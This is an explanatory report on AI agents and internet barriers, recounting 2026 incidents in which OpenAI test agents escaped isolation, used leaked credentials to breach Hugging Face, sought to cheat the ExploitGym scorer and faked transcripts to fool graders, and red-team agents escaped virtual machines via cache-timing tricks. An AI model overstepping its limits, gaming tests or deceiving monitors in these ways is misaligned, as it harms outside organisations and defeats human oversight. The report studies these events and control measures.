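# Should society respond to autonomous AI agents by building new barriers to the internet, and what are the alternatives?

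## How the internet admits traffic, and where a barrier can stand

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a code environment or online accounts, and chooses its own steps towards the goal. During 2026 several AI companies discovered that agents under test had reached the live internet (real websites and services, as opposed to stored copies of pages) and entered systems without permission. In July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models got round the controls that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, though some of the experts in Business Standard's *Worries about AI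 internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) thought this far-fetched. In October Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported that OpenAI would no longer let its most advanced models go online while they train. Other proposals would make agents prove who they are, or let governments switch off models, electricity or networks. All of these are barriers, meaning measures that stop an agent from using the internet or attach conditions to its use. Critics doubt that barriers are the right answer. The internet policy analyst Komaitis (2026), in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, called less internet access for agents "the wrong lesson" to draw from the July incident.

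### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent has to find a train fare and opens the railway's website. Four things happen, usually in well under a second.

The agent's software starts with a name, such as that of the railway's site. Computers on the internet find one another by number, so the software sends the name to the Domain Name System (DNS), a worldwide directory that turns names into numerical addresses. DNS cannot check whether an address is the one the software should reach. OpenAI described a mishap of this kind in tests that an outside firm, Irregular, ran on its models. The models had to find hidden information by exploiting weaknesses in a simulated target, and were told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access anyway, and in one test the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, so looking up the name returned a real address outside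 the exercise.

The agent's computer then connects to the website using TCP/IP, the protocols that split data into packets and carry them across independently run networks. Every packet includes a return address so that the website can reply, but that address belongs to a machine or a network gateway, and many people and programs may share it.

The two computers then set up encryption with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard. The agent's computer, known as the client, first sends a random number, a list of the encryption methods it supports and, usually, its half of a key exchange. The website's server picks a method and sends back its own half. From the two halves, both computers work out the same secret keys, which an eavesdropper cannot do, and they encrypt everything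 that follows. The server then sends its certificate, a file in which a recognised authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. It also signs the whole exchange so far with the matching private key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, so the agent's computer now has good evidence that it has reached the railway. Finally, each side sends a code calculated from the entire exchange, which exposes any tampering.

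The TLS standard (Rescorla) requires the server to authenticate itself but makes this optional for the client. A client sends a certificate only if the server asks for one, and public websites seldom ask because most visitors don't have one. The standard also lets the designers of protocols that run on top of TLS decide how to verify identity. Even a client certificate would show only that the visitor holds a certain key, not whether a person or a program is using it.

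Finally, the client requests a page over the encrypted channel and includes a few lines about itself, such as which browser it runs. The sender can write anything in those lines. The server responds with the page, a login form, or a refusal.

The internet has no built-in check on who or what is making a request. The padlock in a browser's address bar assures visitors of the website's identity but doesn't identify them to the website.

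Websites that need to know who is using them have added their own checks, mostly accounts. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, explain that people log in and the service uses records of passwords, network addresses and sessions to attribute actions to them. This is adequate when one person is behind each account. But an agent may log in once and then carry out thousands of actions, and administrators may be unable to tell whether a person, a program or both carried them out. An account name is also weak evidence of who is acting. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, recounts how OpenAI agents that had taken over an old German-language wiki posed as its human administrator by registering his username with one Latin letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one.

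### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Proposals for controlling agents use the terms authentication, authorisation and delegation. Authentication is checking who is making a request, as when a guard in an office building compares a courier's face with the photograph on her identity card. Authorisation is deciding what a party may do. The guard authorises the courier to enter the post room by giving her a key that opens only that door. Delegation is giving someone permission to act for someone else within stated limits. A client delegates to the courier by giving her a signed note that asks the post room to hand her one parcel, today only. Online, the card and the key correspond to credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission.

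Any one of the courier's card, key and note can be in order while another fails. A courier with a genuine card may have no right to enter the post room. A thief who picks up the key can get in without a card because the lock checks only the key. A leaked password likewise works for a person or an agent. A courier with a real card and the right key can still take the wrong parcel, and nobody can catch that mistake without reading the note.

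Existing internet protocols cannot easily show whether an agent is staying within the authority its operator gave it. As Komaitis points out, they can verify a domain name, validate a certificate or authorise access through OAuth, a common standard that lets a person give one service access to their account at another without sharing the password. He says that today's internet can identify "who is connecting" but will increasingly need to identify "what is acting".

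*The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) lists what such an answer would have to contain: which agent is acting, for whom, who authorised it, to do what, for how long, under what conditions, and whether anyone can check and withdraw the permission. An ordinary web request includes none of this, though the courier's two-line note covers most of it. Accountability becomes harder when an agent passes part of its task to another agent, as a courier might subcontract a delivery. Komaitis and Chowdhury warn that if the chain of delegation becomes opaque, the records may still show which program acted while no person or company answers for it. Signed requests and tokens are attempts to make the courier's note machine-readable.

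### Four places where a barrier can stand

An outbound restriction is a limit that an agent's operator sets on what the agent can reach. It stops a request before it reaches any site by refusing to look up the site's name, dropping the connection or giving the agent no network connection at all. OpenAI's new training set-up uses this kind of restriction. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents keep their browsers and coding tools but use them on saved and indexed copies of web pages, in closed environments with no link to the real sites.

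An inbound restriction is a limit that a website or service sets on who or what may use it. The server applies it when a request arrives, by refusing certain addresses, requiring a login or setting a puzzle.

A shared system of credentials, recognised by many operators and sites, could stand between the agent and the website. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats such systems as part of "agent infrastructure", the technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape its dealings with services, people, institutions and other agents. The remaining place for a barrier is the physical infrastructure of data centres, cables and power supply, without which an agent cannot send a request.

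| Where the barrier stands | Who operates it | Agents it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| At the developer running the agent | The company that trains, tests or hosts the agent | Agents that anyone else runs; agents that find a gap in their test environment |
| At the website | The site's owner, or a firm the owner hires to filter traffic | Agents that pass for people or hold a working password; agents busy on other sites |
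| In a shared credential system | Those who issue the credentials, and the sites that agree to check them | Agents without a credential, at every site that does not demand one; agents using a stolen one |
| At the infrastructure | Cloud providers, network operators and electricity companies, perhaps under government orders | Agents on hardware abroad or in private hands; agents whose host does not know they are there |

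The developer has the most control over an agent because it controls the machine the agent runs on, but that control doesn't extend to models run outside the company. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models behind the July breach. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose files are public and leave out the restrictions its developer would have applied.

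A website's rules apply to every visitor, but some visitors ignore them. ORF Middle East reports that AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, have bypassed blockers and disregarded the machine-readable files in which sites state what automated visitors may fetch. The technology also does not settle whether a site should treat an agent acting for a person as a human visitor or as a bot. ORF Middle East reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, disagree on this question.

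Shared credentials would help with that if enough sites checked them. But whoever issues them gains a say over which agents can do business. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* describes a choice between large platforms that set their own terms for agents and open protocols that give an agent an identity it can use across sites.

The reach of an infrastructure barrier depends on where agents can run, which experts disagree about. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Business Standard that an agent could arrange to run on an outside cloud provider's hardware, where its developer could not unplug it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argued that few machines in the world can host today's strongest models, because they need massive data centres.

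The July breach does not show which of them is right. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes that those agents reached the internet while their weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's own computers, so a person could still have shut them down. The essay predicts that this will soon change as self-sovereign agents emerge, which obtain and pay for their own computing power and which no owner can switch off. Thickstun's view better describes the largest models now, but it depends on how much hardware a capable model needs. It would weaken if capable models became small enough to run in ordinary server rooms.

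### How an agent differs from an older bot

Trading programs, advertising software and price-checking scripts have worked online for decades, and websites have learned to tolerate or block them. These bots follow steps that a programmer wrote. Tang and Saadé note that an observer could for the most part list in advance what such a program would do and how it might fail. If a railway moves its fares to a new page, a script that looks for them on the old one returns an error and stops.

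An agent in the same position looks for the new page. It breaks a loosely worded goal into smaller tasks, picks tools for them and changes the plan when a step fails. Some products sold as agents instead run a language model through a fixed sequence of steps, and for the purpose of barriers these are closer to the old bots.

The best evidence that the difference matters comes from a developer, OpenAI. It wrote in July that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a limit in their test environment, whereas a newer model "often kept trying" and looked for ways to act outside it. OpenAI has an interest in making its products sound formidable, and a writer at The Verge thought its account of the Hugging Face breach read oddly like an advertisement. But OpenAI reported the same behavior when it later investigated a failure of its own. The agents rarely gave up, even on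 tasks that appeared impossible, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they reasoned.

None of this requires an agent to have plans of its own. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Business Standard that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of their test environments was extremely lax. The term "rogue agent", meaning an agent that acts outside what its operator permitted, is therefore contentious. Moody considers it an unhelpful way of making software sound human, and it can also hide the operator's role.

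Blocking one route stops a script, which has no other, but an agent that persists, for whatever reason, may treat the block as another problem to solve. It can also combine tools that are each harmless alone. A barrier's strength against an agent therefore depends on the easiest way around it that the agent can find.

### Judging a measure by a real incident

An incident can be seen as a chain of events. A developer sets a goal and rewards the agent for reaching it. The agent gets through a gap in the test environment to a live service, the service has a flaw or accepts a leaked password, and nobody notices in time. A measure would have made a difference if it had broken one of these links, so every proposal should be judged by which link it would have broken in a real incident and who else it burdens.

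Irregular's mishap shows how the answers can differ. A correct network setting would have stopped the chain of events at the first failure, and would have required some care from the testers. A credential scheme for agents would have helped only if the real site with the matching name had refused visitors without credentials. Cutting power to the data centre would have ended the exercise and all other work there.

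Different barriers can also burden very different people. When OpenAI tightened the environments in which it trains and tests models, it reported great cost and delay to its own research, so the burden fell largely on the party that had created the risk. A login wall on a website affects every reader, including the many who have never used an agent. Measures against shared infrastructure have the widest effects. Business Standard recalls that in 2024 one faulty update from a cybersecurity firm accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world.

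## The breach of Hugging Face and other agent incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its platform's infrastructure. The company didn't know who had launched the agents or which model they ran on, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the same day that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

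Hugging Face worked from the traces the agents left on its computers. OpenAI had the agents' own records and published a technical report on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. It worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

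The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each task an agent must use a particular flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no access to the internet.

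Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, ran in the same tests with reduced safeguards. It accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher on the investigation.

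OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files with one another by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### The breach in five links

The breach had five linked stages, some of which overlapped. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, which uses Coordinated Universal Time.

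1. The agents left the test environment. An internal service supplied them with software packages, and on 8 July agents began to use it as a message board, although each was meant to be isolated from the rest. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their test environments.
2. The agents reached the live internet. The first success came just after midnight on 8 July, when agents opened a public bug-tracking page. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt the next day, but the agent then found a way round them.
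3. The agents obtained credentials. On 10 July one agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users, which were lying exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the message board.
4. The agents entered an outside company. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They needed less than 13 hours to get from one machine to several clusters of machines.
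5. People noticed the agents and traced them late. Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July without knowing who it was. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July, concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI discovered that its agents were involved nine days after the first entry into Hugging Face. During that time, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected any of OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI found out. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some because the intruder had taken them.

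OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face through an alert about activity on its own research computers. Agents had kept attacking those computers after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a cluster. If they had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, which helped confirm the connection when the two companies shared their findings on 20 July.

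The damage was larger than Hugging Face first reported. On 16 July, the company said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. OpenAI's later inventory included credentials for databases, cloud accounts, Hugging Face's private network and its staff messaging system. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and stored files in someone's account at an unnamed storage service. Modal said that its own platform was intact.

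The safety filters on leading commercial AI models also hindered Hugging Face's defenders, though not the intruder. When the defenders tried to use these models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the filters rejected the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The defenders switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose files are public, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says they then finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

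### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI had more than two months to catch the problem. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to break out through the package service and failed, but happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the same place asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own.

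By 26 May agents were reaching the internet without permission. Around that time a team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and some of this forbidden access. Also on 26 May, OpenAI agents in an unrelated experiment, where they had limited permission to browse, used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the platform. This happened about six weeks before the July breach, but OpenAI has found no evidence that connects the two.

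On 27 June a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were exchanging messages through the package service. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it failed. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the credentials, closed the flaw and rebuilt it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

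The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. The repair had closed the route OpenAI knew about, but the agents found another. OpenAI had also trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed, so the agents had some practice.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. The second failure seems to have mattered more. One team saw the messages in May and another in June, but the people in charge of the response in July did not understand what the messages meant. Better detection alone would have done little to prevent this second failure. Someone also needed the authority and the willingness to stop a test because its agents were behaving strangely.

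OpenAI says that the monitoring it now applies to its models' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after the breach, with this behaviour in mind, and it may be less good at detecting the next incident.

### What the agents were after

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The sources differ a little on why they did.

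Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. It concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

METR agrees about the cheating but thinks the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring worked. The people who built ExploitGym accidentally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw the agent is told to use cannot do what the task requires. Most of the agents that caused the trouble were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

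According to Greenblatt, the agents learned within about four hours how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But some had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and their chains of thought show that they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they looked for ways to make a stolen flag appear legitimate. Some offered to ruin their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. When the agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials, they began looking for clues on that platform too.

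OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

METR's account of the motive is more convincing because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its servers. The two explanations also overlap. Greenblatt reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn about the scorer, and that others were looking for solutions to their tasks or for credentials to share.

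Many agents recorded that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One wrote that attacking an outside company with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because of the goal. Another noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. A third agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that over 90% quickly took part.

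OpenAI's follow-up experiments suggest that telling agents where the limits are can help. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software that its coding product uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. If they hold up, precautions that OpenAI already had but left out of the earlier tests would have prevented most of the attacks on outside systems. But even at 1% of the earlier level, a company that launches tens of thousands of agents would still see some attempts.

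The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those it examined. The cases it saw were small, obvious trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, with little sign that they were trying to deceive people. The finding still matters for the fifth link because anyone who traces an agent depends on those records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors finally see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI was describing different runs.

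### Who has checked the story

The account of the attack itself is well supported. Hugging Face and OpenAI reconstructed it from separate records, and METR's reading of the transcripts is broadly consistent with both reconstructions. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to review the material. It warns that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

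There is much less independent evidence about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate, and nearly all of the data METR reviewed dated from 7 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) also noted this limit. METR's investigation did not cover the warnings in May, the response on 19 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or how training had produced the behaviour. The public has only OpenAI's account of these matters, although much of what the company disclosed is unflattering to it.

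METR had asked for a broader investigation. The Decoder reports that its proposal for investigating such incidents includes tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies would deal with the causes. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Similar behaviour in other companies' models

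In July 2026 Anthropic also said that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). As in OpenAI's case, a developer's tests affected outside organisations.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that all five leading models it examined tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* puts the rates at 8% to 14%, which the institute regards as a lower bound. One of the most common methods was attacking a system other than the intended target, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in about half of the runs in which it cheated.

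These percentages don't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. In a cybersecurity test, the model is told to attack something and the only question is whether it attacks the right target, whereas an agent that books train tickets isn't told to attack anything. The figures do show that the behaviour isn't limited to one experimental model at OpenAI, and that it happens often enough for a developer to expect it when running many such tests.

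### Agents under test, on their owners' machines

The models stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout the breach, so the agents depended on OpenAI even while they controlled programs on outside servers. On 12 July many of their runs ended at the same moment, and the activity directed at Hugging Face dropped sharply. METR could not establish why the runs ended.

OpenAI was also able to stop the agents once it decided to, and had been slow only because it didn't know there was anything to stop. It began ending the ExploitGym runs within hours of the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked away their weights, though it found one more version still in use on 29 July. The breach is therefore poor evidence that an AI model can escape its owner and survive elsewhere, or that a government would need to cut power to a data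 centre to stop one.

These agents weren't working for customers either. OpenAI's were being trained or tested, and Anthropic's were taking cybersecurity tests. Only a few OpenAI staff could use the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part lacked the filters and instructions that customers' copies have. OpenAI says those filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. It also says that a second model, which its coding product can use to review risky actions, would have caught most of the dangerous steps in the runs it examined.

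The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a developer that had already tried to keep them off the internet. Barriers aimed at the general public's agents would not have affected them, though a customer's agent can still do harm.

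## AI companies cut their own agents off from the live internet

OpenAI had already banned the agents that broke into Hugging Face from accessing the internet. But the internal service that supplied their software packages was connected to the internet, and OpenAI explained in August that the agents had made this service send their requests. Since then, OpenAI has changed how widely the ban applies and how hard it is to get around.

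### What OpenAI's rule covers

OpenAI now trains its frontier models, the most advanced ones it builds, without access to live websites. The new rule appears in its post of 23 October 2026, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Campbell reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still use real sites.

The rule does not cover customers' agents. OpenAI's products include agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps for people and would be of little use without real websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company's safeguards change as a model moves from research to practical work by employees and then to use by customers. During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model to behave as intended, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. As the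 model gains access, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

This division fits the July breach, which involved no customers' agents. But it means the rule protects websites only from models in OpenAI's laboratory. If a model passes its review and then misbehaves when a customer uses it, other safeguards have to stop it.

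OpenAI says it will keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Campbell points out that the company didn't describe what those safeguards would look like. OpenAI bases the rule on the current state of alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), monitoring, and the security of internet infrastructure. It controls only part of this, since thousands of other organisations are responsible for securing that infrastructure. Without a stated threshold, nobody outside the company can tell how close OpenAI is to lifting the rule, or object that it has done so too early.

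### Saved pages in place of live sites

A model that will browse for customers needs to practise browsing. OpenAI's agents practise on a store of saved and indexed web pages, which the company calls an "offline world". Their requests go to this store, so no outside company receives them, whatever they contain.

An agent that has to find a train fare can use the store to practise finding the railway's fares page and reading the right line of the table. But the price may be out of date, and the agent can't buy a ticket through a saved page. OpenAI offers some business customers a similar restriction, called offline web search, and warns on its help page that pages may be missing, incomplete or older than the live version. The training store probably has similar gaps.

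Google has gone further in imitating a working web. GoogleWatchBlog's *Mirror Web* (2026) describes a copy of the internet in which Google tests agents that shop and carry out other tasks in a browser. When an agent opens YouTube, the browser shows the usual address and an encrypted connection, but the test environment secretly redirects all traffic to a local server. That server creates security certificates as needed, which works because whoever controls a browser can change which authorities it trusts.

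Google has other AI agents build these sites. Some research a site, some program it and some criticise the result, and they keep correcting it until it behaves like a real shop or social network. Google can then plant hidden commands in the pages to see whether the agent under test obeys them. It runs more than 1,000 of these attack scenarios a day. GoogleWatchBlog presents the system as a way to test products, not as a limit on training. Still, the system suggests that developers can overcome some of the limits of saved pages if they are willing to pay.

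Google wants its copies to be convincing because a model that notices a test may behave differently, which would distort the results. But it is more dangerous for a model to mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic has described cybersecurity tests in which its model, Claude, was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm running the tests, Claude did have access, and it found real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. An agent trained only on copies might be more inclined to assume that nothing it touches is real. It is not yet known whether offline training has this effect, and developers would need to find out before moving such an agent to live websites.

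### A limit that holds when the agent works against it

According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI now requires its limits to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach" them. Network settings for ordinary programs only have to prevent accidents, but OpenAI's engineers now have to treat the agent as an attacker already inside their systems.

*AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a commentary in the security magazine SC Media, draws a similar lesson for companies that use agents, arguing that the boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on what an agent produces. The writer's research team had studied seven cases in which agents in popular coding tools got out of their sandboxes. The trouble in those cases came from trusted software outside the sandbox, and OpenAI's package service was the same kind of software.

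OpenAI now uses three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts what the agent's programs may do. The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the agent's work from the physical hardware. Network controls cut the entire cluster of computers off from the internet. This third layer addresses the July failure most directly, because an agent that breaks out of its own environment should find no internet connection on the surrounding computers either.

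Some connections remain. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible at present because some monitoring and testing processes need to reach outside systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that after July the company kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, which staff need to follow a training run, record it and check who is using the system. Some of the remaining gaps therefore exist partly to support the monitoring meant to catch an escaping agent.

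### The escape of September 2026

OpenAI already had an offline environment when a model got out of it. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI says that on 20 September a model exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the internet's directory of names. Business Standard reports that the agent was being trained in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and that it reached another company's chatbot. IANS describes the access as brief and limited but dates it to 2 September. TechCentral.ie also gives 20 September, so IANS or its source probably dropped a zero.

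The known harm was slight compared with July, but the failure was similar. Both times, OpenAI believed that an environment was sealed, but a supporting service provided a way out. This was the package service in July and the name-lookup service in September. The rule therefore failed at least once before OpenAI announced it publicly.

OpenAI staff let a suspicious run continue in June, but in September, after an agent contacted a chatbot, the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape. The change in response is good evidence that OpenAI had become more willing to act on a warning.

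It is weaker evidence that monitoring can replace a barrier. A monitor that detects unauthorised internet access can shorten an escape, but only after the agent has reached something outside. The harm depends on what the agent reaches and how soon somebody stops it. The July agents spread across Hugging Face's servers within hours, so a delay that is harmless when an agent is questioning a chatbot could be serious when it has found a working password. SC Media cites a Reuters report that OpenAI told lawmakers it was developing automated shutdown capabilities. These could shorten the delay between an alert and a stop, but false alarms would end some runs.

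### OpenAI's agents attack OpenAI's barrier

OpenAI tested the new barrier by telling teams of agents to find a way out, a practice known as red-teaming. The agents were built from the OpenAI models that were best at hacking, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber. TechCentral.ie reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

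Some agents escaped from their virtual machines by combining several previously unknown software flaws. Others passed messages between machines that OpenAI meant to keep apart, by changing data in a processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and timing how long the data took to load. The agents also found weaknesses in almost every service that still had outside connections, and these gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and informed the vendors. It also contributed repairs to widely used open-source software, including the Linux kernel.

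OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This leaves open the possibility that a capable agent could get through the barrier with effort, though the monitors would probably detect it.

OpenAI also says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past its security, according to TechCentral.ie. The claim is easier to believe for an exercise than for ordinary training, because OpenAI knew which agents it had told to escape and could compare their records with the alarms. An exercise is weaker evidence that monitoring would catch a model that tried to escape without being told to. OpenAI said in November that its monitors do better when a model writes down its intention to cheat in its chain of thought. Future models may be less open in their reasoning, and OpenAI accepts that more powerful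 ones may find weaknesses it has missed.

OpenAI has therefore made red-teaming permanent, and uses the results to decide whether training can go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for success. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

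### Which links of the July breach the rule breaks

If the network barrier holds, it breaks the second link, the agents' access to the live internet, and the third and fourth links then fail too. A store of saved pages could easily contain leaked passwords like the ones the agents found, but the agents couldn't reach the sites where those passwords work. Hugging Face would have been safe from these agents even if it had fixed none of its own flaws.

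OpenAI has only partly broken the first link. It has made it harder for an agent to leave its test environment, but its red team still managed to do so before the latest repairs. The agents' message board did not depend on the public internet, and there is no sign that their attacks on OpenAI's own research computers did either. Offline training therefore protects outsiders much better than it protects the developer. To prevent unauthorised cooperation, OpenAI also lets agents communicate only with approved partners and, as Campbell reports, has added checks for models that try to collaborate.

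Saved pages can also help an agent cheat. A large enough collection might include the research paper and code that gave the July agents their ideas about the scoring. OpenAI can leave such pages out, but someone has to think to do so for every test.

An offline rule helps with the fifth link, the late discovery, because it makes monitoring simpler. Any connection to a live website is a reason to stop the run, whereas a monitor watching an agent that is allowed to browse has to judge which of its many outside connections are improper.

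### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic tightened its controls in steps. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes wider monitoring of its own staff's agents and controls to prevent employees from accidentally running an agent with weaker safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that a new detector looks for a model that is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it, or unexpectedly online. If the detector finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

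Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through a sandbox's boundary to reach outside resources without permission. It did find several sandboxes that staff had misconfigured. Models had exploited those mistakes but had not broken into any outside system.

TechCentral.ie reports that by late October Anthropic had gone further and disabled live web access for its internal evaluations. IANS reports that Anthropic had disclosed a series of unintended actions by Claude against outside organisations, some involving US government websites, and that the White House responded with a directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

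The earlier incidents in which Claude mistook real systems for simulated ones happened in environments that outside partners ran, so a ban on internal tests would not have prevented them. Anthropic has therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices such as verifying before every test that the environment is isolated and keeping cybersecurity tests offline by default. Verifying isolation would probably have been enough in those cases, since nobody had intended Claude to be online, and it is much cheaper than building a copy of the web.

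### What isolation costs

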